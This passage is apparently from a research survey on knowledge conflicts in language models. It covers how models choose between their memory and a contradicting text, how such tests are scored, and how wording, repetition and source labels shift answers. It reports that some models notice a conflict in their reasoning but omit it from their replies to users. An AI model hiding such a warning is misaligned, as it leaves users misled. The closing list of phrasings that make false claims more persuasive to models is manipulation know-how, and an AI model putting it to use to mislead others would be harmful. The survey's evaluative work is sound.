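Pham Van and Tran apply this scoring to fixed rules, such as "always follow the text". A rule is fixed if it doesn't depend on π, the share of texts in a particular setting that are right. *S*(1) is the rule's average score when every text is right, and *S*(0) is its average score when every text is wrong.

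Out of *N* questions, π*N* have a right text and contribute π*N* · *S*(1) points in total. The other (1 − π)*N* contribute (1 − π)*N* · *S*(0). Adding these and dividing by *N* gives the average score:

*S*(π) = π · *S*(1) + (1 − π) · *S*(0)

This is a straight line in π from *S*(0) to *S*(1). The derivation assumes that only the share of right texts changes between settings. If the false texts in one setting are much more persuasive than those in another, *S*(0) changes too.

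If a model always follows the text and scores +70 on right texts and −70 on wrong ones, its overall score is 70π − 70(1 − π) = 140π − 70, where π is the share of texts that are right. A model that ignores the text and answers from memory gets the same score whatever the text contains. In the GRACE experiments, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 43.4% of questions correctly from memory and 44.6% incorrectly, for a score of −1.2. The two models score the same when 140π − 70 = −1.2, or π ≈ 0.49. The model that follows the text scores 56 if 90% of the texts are right, but −56 if only 10% are.

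In this example, answering from memory is barely useful, since a model that declined every question would score higher, at 0. Knowing when to trust memory would help. If Qwen could recognise all its wrong answers and decline those questions, it would score 43.4 at every value of π. To do better, the text-follower would then need about 81% of its texts to be right, rather than 49%.

The best available score at each π follows the upper edge of all these lines. Pham Van and Tran conclude that a fixed rule loses wherever it is not the best one. That is true almost by definition, and it doesn't rule out a fixed rule that is good everywhere. A reader that could always recognise a false text, and knew the right answer, would score 100 at both ends. The practical case against fixed rules is that none of the thirteen existing methods they tested came close. The table shows some of the scores with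 Qwen:

| Method | Right texts | Wrong texts |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the text | 71.1 | −66.7 |
| Weigh the text against memory | 70.5 | −63.9 |
| Astute RAG, which puts memory first | 40.1 | −8.4 |
| GenRead, which ignores the text | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 |

The second row is the most surprising. The prompt told Qwen that neither source was automatically authoritative and not to follow either blindly, yet it did hardly better on wrong texts than when it had to use only the text. It also did no better when the false answer was absurd. George Washington is the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong texts, including one that makes him a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen scored −73.3 on these 101 texts and −61.7 on the others. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 resisted implausible passages much better than plausible ones, so the effect of implausibility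 may depend on the model or the kind of text.

Adjusting the rule to the size of the disagreement doesn't solve the problem either. A method called AdaCAD gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, but a large change can come from a text that corrects the model or one that misleads it. Pham Van and Tran gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrong texts for 267 questions it could answer from memory. With AdaCAD, it answered 69.7% of them wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, it usually declined to answer and gave wrong answers to 19.9%.

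### A system with an adjustable level of trust

Pham Van and Tran's system first has the model write short notes from memory, and estimates how reliable each note is. The model then gives the answer the text supports and its own answer. A separate program chooses between them, or declines, using a value of π that the user supplies. With π set to the true share of right texts, the system beat the best existing method by 21 to 26 points when at most half the texts were right, but by almost nothing when nearly all were right.

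Setting π correctly seems to have mattered less than the paper's argument implies. The scores in the table above are for π = 0.25. When half the texts are right, the system averages about 41 with π left at 0.25. With π correctly set to 0.5, it averages only about 37, a figure inferred from the reported margin over Astute RAG. When three quarters of the texts are right, the fixed setting is again slightly ahead, at about 53 to 51. The correct setting did help at the extremes. Removing the notes lowered Qwen's score by 21.7 points, so most of the improvement probably came from drawing out the model's knowledge before it answered.

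The system also depends on the model having useful knowledge. Answering from memory, Qwen got 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law wrong. The system scored 2.0 on that set, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. It was also overconfident on another external test, where it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

A more basic limit of scoring by truth is that the experimenter needs to know the true answer, which is easy for a question about wood but not for the disputed questions in *Task Matters*. The model also has to estimate how reliable the text is, and a single document seldom provides enough evidence for that.

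### Reporting the disagreement

A model that doesn't know which source is right can still tell the user that the sources disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) use this as their standard in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. They imagine a user who supplies a false document without realising it is false, and ask what kind of reply would reduce the harm.

One of their items describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest. His neck veins are swollen, his heart sounds are inaudible and his breath sounds are normal. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around the lung. The user asks the model to use the document either in personal study notes or in an emergency department's treatment protocol.

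Suppose the model writes the protocol but substitutes the right treatment without saying so. The reply is true, but the hospital doesn't learn that its source is wrong and may use it again. Luo and colleagues would give the model credit for completing the task but not for detecting the conflict, which requires pointing out the disagreement explicitly. They also record whether the model corrects the claim, whether a reader can tell which parts came from the document, and whether the reader has enough information to check the claim independently. If the model refuses, they record whether it offers a useful alternative.

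The researchers started with 150 difficult exam questions on health, psychology and economics. A language model judged that 142 of them had a wrong option that could pass for true. To make sure the tested models knew the facts, the researchers then kept only the 86 questions that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Guesses would rarely pass this filter, but it also limits the results to facts that all five models know well.

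A separate multiple-choice test applied the same accuracy filter to a smaller sample of these questions and to items from ConflictQA and FaithEval. The models had to justify each answer in two to four sentences. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the replies mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Models that adopted the document's answer usually gave no sign of noticing the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Qwen model more often pointed it out but still adopted the false answer.

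The models accepted FaithEval's passages least often. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that obviously false claims are easy to resist, while Ming and colleagues count the same resistance as a failure. Both judgments can be reasonable because Ming and colleagues' prompt told the model to answer only from the passage, and Luo and colleagues' prompt did not.

### What models notice and what they report

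Luo and colleagues compared all five models' replies with the reasoning that preceded them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications to the user. Chat services often hide this reasoning, so a user would miss the warning. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning. Some of these differences could come from how much of a model's reasoning its developer makes available.

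The models also differed on realistic tasks. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high. Either could be a good response to a false treatment protocol, but a test that gave credit only for completed tasks would favour GPT-5.4.

The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose conflicts a user would also find hardest to spot. The same five models had rated the documents' plausibility, without seeing the task, so this result partly confirms that models object to documents they find unconvincing. Ratings from doctors or economists would better indicate which errors a professional might miss.

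Claude Opus 4.8 graded the replies, so the bias that Sun, Bai and Dredze found in GPT-4o could also have affected these results. The tested models sometimes warned of a conflict when the document was accurate. Luo and colleagues think their generated documents may contain some accidental errors, which would make a few of these warnings correct. Even so, detection rates mean little without the rate of warnings about accurate documents, as with GPT-4 on WikiContradict.

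## Scoring the answers and checking the effect of wording

Experimenters usually score the replies with the memorisation ratio, which is the number of answers from memory divided by the total number of answers from memory or the text. The ratio changes with the mix of questions, and the replies change with the wording of the prompt.

### How unknown facts lower the ratio

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contradicts the true answer. The model had learned 600 of the answers but not the other 400.

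| Invented data | Questions | Memory answers | Text answers | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 600 | 120 | 360 | 120 | 0.25 |
| Facts it never learned | 400 | 0 | 380 | 20 | 0 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 120 | 740 | 140 | 0.14 |

Adding the unknown facts lowers the ratio from 0.25 to 0.14. This makes the model seem much more likely to answer from the text instead of from what it has learned, although its answers about the known facts are all the same as before.

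The same arithmetic can create a difference between two models. Suppose a small model has learned 300 of the 1,000 answers, a large one has learned 900, and both otherwise behave as in the table. Their ratios over all the questions are 0.07 and 0.22. The ratios differ only because the large model has learned more answers, but a researcher might conclude that larger models are more likely to favor learned answers over a contradicting text.

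Asking each question closed-book first prevents most of this. Longpre and colleagues used a weaker filter, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly from the intact passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* applied the same filter to a reader trained with several passages per question, and found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. However, the reader may never have learned some of those facts.

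### Reading the answer

Researchers have four common ways of deciding which answer a model gave, and each tends to go wrong differently.

In a multiple-choice test, researchers often take the option letter that the model gives the highest probability as its next token. The typical error is that this letter differs from the answer the model would have written. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which is scored as A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring heavily misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write its letter on a separate line after its justification.

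When a model replies in free text, a program searches the reply for each answer and its known aliases. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", or count a name that the model mentioned only to reject. The missed forms may affect the ratio less than the raw shares. In Longpre's sample of 40 "other" answers from T5, 7.5% were forms of the original answer and 12.5% were forms of the substitute. If that sample is typical, counting these forms as the answers they match would raise the share of text answers on the training questions from 47% to about 51%, but the ratio only from about 30% to 31%.

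A log-probability comparison scores the model without generating a reply. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to "Warsaw" and "London" as continuations of the prompt, and count the more probable one as its answer. This method always selects one of the two names, even if the model would have written neither. Without an adjustment for length, it can also favour names with fewer tokens, since every extra token lowers the total probability.

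A model used as a judge can recognise an answer that is phrased unusually, but it may grade a reply by what it learned in training instead of by the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) swapped the reference answers to science questions for random wrong ones. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

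### Measuring how far the probabilities move

All four methods record a single answer, so they miss a passage that raises the probability of "London" from 5% to 45% without making it the top choice. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, introduces two scores for such shifts. Let *p*(*a*|*c*,*q*) be the probability of answer *a* to question *q* with context *c* in the prompt, and *p*(*a*|*q*) its average over the possible contexts. The persuasion score of a context is

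ψ(*c*,*q*) = Σ *p*(*a*|*c*,*q*) · ln[*p*(*a*|*c*,*q*) / *p*(*a*|*q*)], summed over the answers.

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. A score of 0 means that the probabilities with this context are the same as the average. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over the contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · ψ(*c*,*q*) = I(*C*;*A*|*q*) = H(*A*|*q*) − H(*A*|*C*,*q*)

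Here I is the mutual information between the context and the answer, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula shows how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

Suppose a model considers two possible capitals for an invented country, Orlo and Vess. After a sentence naming Orlo, it gives Orlo a probability of 0.8 and Vess 0.2. After a sentence naming Vess, it gives the reverse. If the two sentences are equally likely, each city averages 0.5, and both sentences have the same persuasion score:

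0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats

The susceptibility score is therefore also 0.19, out of a maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two answers. Suppose that for Poland the probability of Warsaw is 0.98 after a true sentence and 0.90 after a sentence naming London instead. The susceptibility score is then only about 0.015, because the sentences hardly affect the answer.

Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of small open models, with 122 kinds of fact. For each kind they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the yes-or-no questions. If the scores are good measures, contexts that change the answer should also score higher than those that don't. They scored significantly higher for 59% of the open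 questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no ones, so the scores are more convincing for open questions.

The results also depend on the chosen contexts. Each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so 99% of those used to compute its susceptibility score were about something else. To save computation, Du and colleagues looked only at the next token, which can't distinguish answers that begin with the same word, such as "New York" and "New Delhi".

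The persuasion score doesn't show which answer a context favors, so the sentences naming Orlo and Vess score the same. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a targeted persuasion score. In its simplest form, this is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus its probability without it. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each city and the target is Vess, the sentence naming Vess scores +0.3 and the one naming Orlo scores −0.3. Other versions give partial credit for near misses, such as a film rating of 7 when the target is 9. In one experiment, contradictory information had more influence at the start or end of a context than in the middle, but this difference did not show in the models' final answers.

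### Confidence and the size of the falsehood

A probability can also measure how confident a model is in its answer before it reads the text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) compared models' confidence in their closed-book answers with how often the models then followed a passage. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, Olympic records, news and other subjects, and then altered the answers in the pages by controlled amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They also changed names, replacing Miami, for example, with Fort Lauderdale, the invented "Marisole" or the comical "Miameme".

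Models followed the altered text less often the further it departed from the truth. They also followed it less often when they had been more confident in their closed-book answer, as measured by its average token probability. Each 10-point rise in confidence went with a fall of about 1 to 4.5 points in the share of answers that followed the text, depending on the subject and the model.

Token probability is a poor guide to whether a model knows a fact. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were right. For GPT-4o the figures were 68% and 47%. Because a model can guess with high confidence, a filter based on token probability would let through many facts the model doesn't know.

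ClashEval also includes cases where the passage corrects a wrong memory. The table gives results for four of the six models.

| Model | Right memory, wrong passage: kept memory | Followed passage | Neither | Wrong memory, right passage: followed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
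| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o were almost equally good at accepting corrections, but GPT-4o adopted falsehoods roughly twice as often. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had nearly the same memorisation ratio on the wrong passages, 0.27 and 0.28, but Llama 3 gave neither answer almost twice as often.

Another table in the paper lists GPT-4o's "context bias", its tendency to follow a wrong passage when its memory is right, as 30.4%. This is exactly half of 60.8%, and the other models' figures are also halved. The smaller figures seem to be percentages of all conflicts, including those in which the passage was right. The larger figures fit the paper's definition of context bias better, because it covers only cases with a right memory and a wrong passage.

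Wu, Wu and Zou also varied the instructions to GPT-4. It followed the text less often when encouraged to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere to the text literally. Wording can have a very large effect even when the instructions don't change.

### Thirty-one models and 218 capitals

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment on capital cities by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick with 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt states a falsehood about a country's capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for that country's capital. The 47,299 prompts pair each of 218 countries with nearly every other country's capital, so they test only 218 facts, with about 217 prompts for each. Fouilhé and colleagues also used five smaller sets of facts, on athletes' sports, books'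 authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages.

One scoring method searched up to ten tokens of the model's output for either city, and the other compared log-probabilities. Across models, the two methods' estimates of how often the model answered from memory were very closely correlated (*r* ≈ 0.98). Their estimates of how often it gave the text's answer agreed less well (*r* ≈ 0.73), mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the log-probability method cannot record.

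To measure recall without a conflict, they removed the false statement and had each model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is". Across all six kinds of fact, Pythia's recall rose from 13% for the 160-million-parameter model to 53% for the 12-billion one. Recall for the base versions of Qwen3, which were only pretrained, rose from 28% to 64%. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the books' authors. Their near-zero rate of memory answers on those questions therefore reflects a failure to recall the author rather than a tendency to follow the text over a recalled answer. By contrast, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages.

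This also affects the finding that larger models rely more on memory. The rank correlation between size and the share of memory answers was 0.43 for official languages and 0.48 for capitals, which most models knew, but between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four kinds of fact, which they knew less well. The invented example above would produce the same pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues report the baseline beside the conflict results but apparently don't restrict those results to facts each model recalled, so part of the correlation probably comes from larger models knowing more.

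### The same question in five wordings

To test the effect of wording, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and changed only what followed it. The model had to answer the question "What is the capital of Poland?" or complete one of four openings: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They ran 2,000 prompts for each combination of model and wording.

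The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the memory answer 0.0% of the time after the plain question, 71.0% after "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% after the version with "Of course". For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 2.1% after the plain question to 95.2% after the "Of course" version. Depending on the wording used, a researcher could have concluded that both models almost always follow the text or that they almost always answer from memory. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest share of memory answers.

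| Family | Gap between wordings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6 to 16.4 |
| Pythia | 22.6 (160M) to 89.8 (12B) |
| Qwen3, base | up to 91.5 (8B) |
| Qwen3, after further training | up to 95.0 (14B) |
| Ministral-3, base | up to 81.3 (8B) |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | up to 67.4 (3B) |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | up to 82.4 (14B) |

The largest effect of wording is 80 points in the abstract but 95 in the body of the paper. The 95 is the gap for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this test of all 31 models. The 80 matches a separate test of Pythia alone, with and without 128 tokens of unrelated text, in which wording changed the share of text answers by at least 80 points. The figure in the abstract probably dates from before the larger test. It is too low as an upper limit even for Pythia, since the 12-billion-parameter model reached 89.8 points.

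Some reported effects of wording come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) phrased the instructions for ordinary benchmarks in 12 ways. On one set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the wording, when the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the options. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation of its scores across the wordings was only half a percentage point. Fouilhé and colleagues probably used log-probabilities in their five-wording test too, so it is worth repeating with written answers.

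Still, scoring is unlikely to explain a change from 0% to 95%. Qwen3's preference between the two cities reversed in nearly every prompt, and neither city's name depends on the format of the answer. Hua and colleagues also kept the task the same, whereas the phrases in the other study gave cues about the answer. "Of course" suggests that it is common knowledge, and "I learned that" suggests that it is new. A model that responds to those cues may be interpreting the prompt sensibly.

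Individual answers can change with the wording even when the average score is stable. When people marked the replies in Hua's study, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. This consistency matters more than the average for a conflict test, which has to decide whether a model knows each fact. Fouilhé's recall baseline has a related weakness, because it used the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is" while the main conflict test used a question.

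In 17 of the 31 models, memory answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about often. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was one of the exceptions, and wording may also explain why. It gave the memory answer in only about 1% of the main prompts, so there were almost no memory answers to compare between countries.

### Filler text and further training

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a filler passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of filler, the 2.8-billion Pythia model's share of text answers rose from 29% to 93%. When the filler came before the false statement, the share was only 41%. Other model families didn't reliably show the same effect. The filler lowered the share by 28 points for the 4-billion Qwen3 model and by 39 points for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A coherent passage supporting the false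 statement, however, raised the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

Another control suggests that Pythia simply copied many of its text answers. The researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model still preferred London-type answers 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the original statement. The 12-billion model's rate fell from 51% to 9%, so the "not" evidently affected its answers. But with the plant-cell passage, the 2.8-billion model chose the city that the statement ruled out 64% of the time, so most of its 93% for the original statement isn't good evidence that it accepted the claim.

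Averaged over the six kinds of fact, further training after pretraining lowered the share of memory answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct. On books' authors alone, the share fell by 59.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 for the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

These differences may not hold in ordinary use. The researchers gave every model plain text, without the formatting that chat models expect, to keep the inputs identical, and the ten-token limit prevented reasoning models from reasoning before they answered. The effects are also smaller than many of those caused by changes in wording, so phrasing the question differently might have reversed some of them.

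### What a report should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a test of this kind:

- how many of the facts each model recalled with no passage, under the wording used in the conflict test, and the results for those facts alone;
- the shares of memory answers, text answers, refusals and other replies, along with any ratio;
- which of the two answers was true, and which one the instructions called for;
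- how the researchers read the answers, and how often a second method or a check by hand disagreed;
- the complete prompt, including any chat formatting and limit on length, with the lowest and highest results over several wordings;
- the results when an irrelevant text of the same length replaces the contradiction.

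## What makes a model follow the text or its memory

Some studies suggest that models usually keep their answers when a text contradicts them, while others suggest that they accept almost any contradicting text. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, a model trained on NewsQA gave the edited text's answer only 5% of the time on familiar questions. In Xie's study, ChatGPT accepted nearly all of the passages written for the study.

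Later work explains part of this difference. Several studies find that models tend to rely on their memory more for famous facts than for obscure ones, to prefer texts that agree with their memory, and to respond strongly to instructions. Other findings, such as the effect of further training and whether a model keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones, depend on the model or the test.

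### Coherence and training

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to coherence, since edited passages keep clues to the old answer that newly written ones lack. This fits Xie's comparison, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence in the experiments and lists this as a limitation.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tests this more directly in three families of models by comparing short false substitutions with coherent passages that offer evidence for a falsehood. Models trained to follow instructions were much more likely than the base versions to reject the short substitutions and answer from memory. With the coherent passages, both kinds of model followed the text 88–100% of the time. Because these passages added both coherence and evidence, either could have made the difference.

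Some reader models accept edited passages too, so coherence can't be the whole explanation. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi replaced names much as Longpre and colleagues had, but varied how many retrieved passages came with each question in both training and testing. The table shows results on Natural Questions for a T5-based reader that combines all the passages before answering.

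| Passages in training | Passages in test | Original answer | Substitute | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.0% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.2% | 70.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

The edits leave the same kinds of clues in every row, yet answers from memory nearly disappear once the reader has trained on 20 or more passages per question. The reason is probably that larger sets of training passages contained the answer more often, which also mattered in Longpre's experiments. Sets of 100 retrieved passages contained it for 89% of questions, compared with only 49% for single passages. However, each row covers only the questions its own reader got right, so the readers may also differ in how many of those facts they had memorised.

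*Three Regimes* attributes the low ratios to the number of agreeing passages in the prompt. But the reader trained on 100 passages relied on memory just as little when it was given only one at test time. The number did have some effect on TriviaQA, where that reader's ratio was 13.3% with one passage and 8.5% with 100.

### A single false sentence

The "regimes" in the study's title are three situations. In the first, the model sees only a contradicting text, and Jeripity Venkata expects the quality of the text to matter most. In the second, the prompt also includes the model's own answer, and how well the model learned the fact should matter most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

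The experiments used 450 PopQA questions, divided equally into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as another film director, and stated it in one sentence. Five models answered under several conditions, for a total of 9,970 calls. Every column of figures in the table except the first shows how often each model gave the false answer.

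| Model | Right with no text | Sentence alone | Earlier answer quoted | Earlier answer in conversation | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

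Four of the five models accepted the lone sentence at least 96% of the time, although it offered no evidence. A text evidently doesn't need a persuasive argument to override a model's answer when nothing else in the prompt contradicts the text. This result is hard to reconcile with the rejected substitutions in *Rewired or Gated?*, since all five models are instruction-tuned. The studies used different models and prompts, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

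Claude followed the sentence less often, 85.1% of the time, after giving its own answer earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata concludes that only the structure of the conversation differed from the condition that quoted the earlier answer in a single message. But in the published prompts, the later message in the conversation also began with "New source disagrees", and that warning alone could have made the models more careful. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because a quarter of its replies in the conversation gave neither answer. Without those replies, it followed the sentence about 72% of the time.

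The study counted questions even when the model had answered them wrongly closed-book, which happened on 38–60% of questions, depending on the model. A breakdown for the condition that quoted the earlier answer suggests that this mattered little for most models. Claude, for example, gave the false answer on 93.2% of the questions it had got right and 95.4% of those it had got wrong. But Llama did so on 56.6% and 83.0%, so including facts it didn't know made it look considerably more compliant.

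### Famous facts and absurd answers

In the conversation, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 and Llama showed similar declines, while Gemini's rate barely moved. (The paper's discussion warns that GPT-5.5 follows 94.6% of false sentences even about the best-known subjects. According to its own table, that is the figure for the least-known, and the right one is 71.0%.)

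Models are more likely to know famous facts, so part of this decline may reflect the difference between what they know and what they guess. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the main analysis doesn't control for whether the closed-book answer was right. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found the same pattern on PopQA with older models, and Fouilhé and colleagues found it for capital cities in 17 of 31 models. The capital-city result is better evidence, because most of those models knew nearly all the capitals.

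The false answers may also have contributed. Llama was the only model that resisted the lone sentence much more for famous subjects, so Jeripity Venkata read the 60 cases in which it kept its own answer. Most involved facts it knew. In a minority, the randomly chosen answer was impossible. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963. If a model detects such errors more easily when the subject is famous, its resistance to them will look like an effect of popularity.

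Removing all 60 questions roughly halved the association between popularity and the answers in the conversation. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.34 to 0.16. But those questions also included the facts that Llama had defended most firmly, so removing them would have weakened the association even if every false answer had been plausible. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from absurd answers.

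### Instructions

The wording of the task had the largest effect in the study. On 100 of the questions, all five models gave the false answer almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer in only 6–12% of cases. Gemini's drop is notable because it didn't resist the false sentence by default, and its own earlier answer had hardly affected its response.

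Llama and DeepSeek followed this instruction much less reliably, and it doesn't always work for strong models either. In *Task Matters*, a plausible contradiction usually changed GPT-5.2's answer despite a similar instruction. An unsupported sentence with a warning is probably easier to ignore than a plausible passage. The effect has the same direction in both studies, but its size depends on the text.

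### Majorities and repetition

When several documents disagree, the number on each side may affect which answer a model gives. Jin and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 different mixes of true and misleading passages, and it tended to choose the answer supported by more passages, a tendency they call the "majority rule".

Chen, Zhang and Choi found that a few passages can outweigh many. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for each question contained the answer. When they replaced the answer with a substitute in all of these except the one the model weighted most, the model still gave the original answer more often than the substitute (41% to 33%). When they replaced it in a random half, the model gave the original 52% of the time and the substitute 25%.

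They conclude from the second result that the reader uses memory to break ties. Another explanation is that the intact passages were more convincing, since the edited ones still contained clues to the original answer. The reader favoured the original answer less when the substitute was more realistic, which fits this explanation.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of a true majority from that of repetition. They showed 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. They then added a source to each table and measured how much the probabilities of the models' answers changed. For example, if a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.7 when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user,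 its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. Most of them favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers put one government table against the same social media claim in three forms:

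| Social media claim | Average shift caused by the change | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table credited to both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating a text made the models more likely to follow it, whether or not a second person had confirmed it. This may also partly explain why models follow the majority of passages, since adding passages that support an answer also repeats that answer. Telling the models not to let repetition influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Training a small Gemma 3 model further and prompting it to consider the sources reduced the effect by up to 79%.

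The people and places are fictional, so the models have no memories of them that could favour either table. The results therefore show how models choose between two texts, but not whether a trusted source would make a model give up something it knows. The models also had to pick one of two options, although 11 of the 13 kept the same order of preference among sources when "Can't be answered" was available.

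### Right and wrong memories

Jin and colleagues found, as Xie's study had, that models prefer passages that agree with their memory. In both studies, each model had itself written the passages that agreed with its memory, which may have made it unusually likely to follow them.

Jin and colleagues report that capable models keep their wrong answers more often than their right ones. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. They gave each model three passages that contradicted its closed-book answer. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 18.1% when its memory was right and the passages were wrong, but 50.7% when its memory was wrong and the passages were right.

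Other tests have mostly not reproduced this result. Among the other seven models, only the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed a clear difference in that direction on the same questions, and the difference nearly vanished on TriviaQA. Kortukov and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, repeated a wrong answer only 3.5% of the time when a real document corrected it. In *Three Regimes*, Llama 4 defended its right answers more, and the other four models showed no significant difference.

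The scoring may have exaggerated how often ChatGPT kept wrong answers from memory. Without passages, its answers matched the reference exactly for only 25.8% of the questions, but on average they contained 59.8% of the reference's words. Many of the inexact answers were therefore probably right but wordy. If the researchers required an exact match when they sorted right memories from wrong ones, some of the answers that ChatGPT kept were marked wrong but were correct.

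### How someone phrases a falsehood

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) turned 3,462 false claims into 65,778 statements by phrasing each in 19 ways. For example, after a statement that London is the capital of France, they asked the model whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. They counted the statement as accepted only if the model answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. For each model, they kept only the facts for which it had answered both questions correctly without the statement.

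On average across 16 models, the more persuasive forms included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to an authority, suppositions, emotional appeals and speech addressed to a child ("Okay sweetie"). The less persuasive forms were reports of another person's belief, weak claims ("might be"), questions and counterfactual statements.

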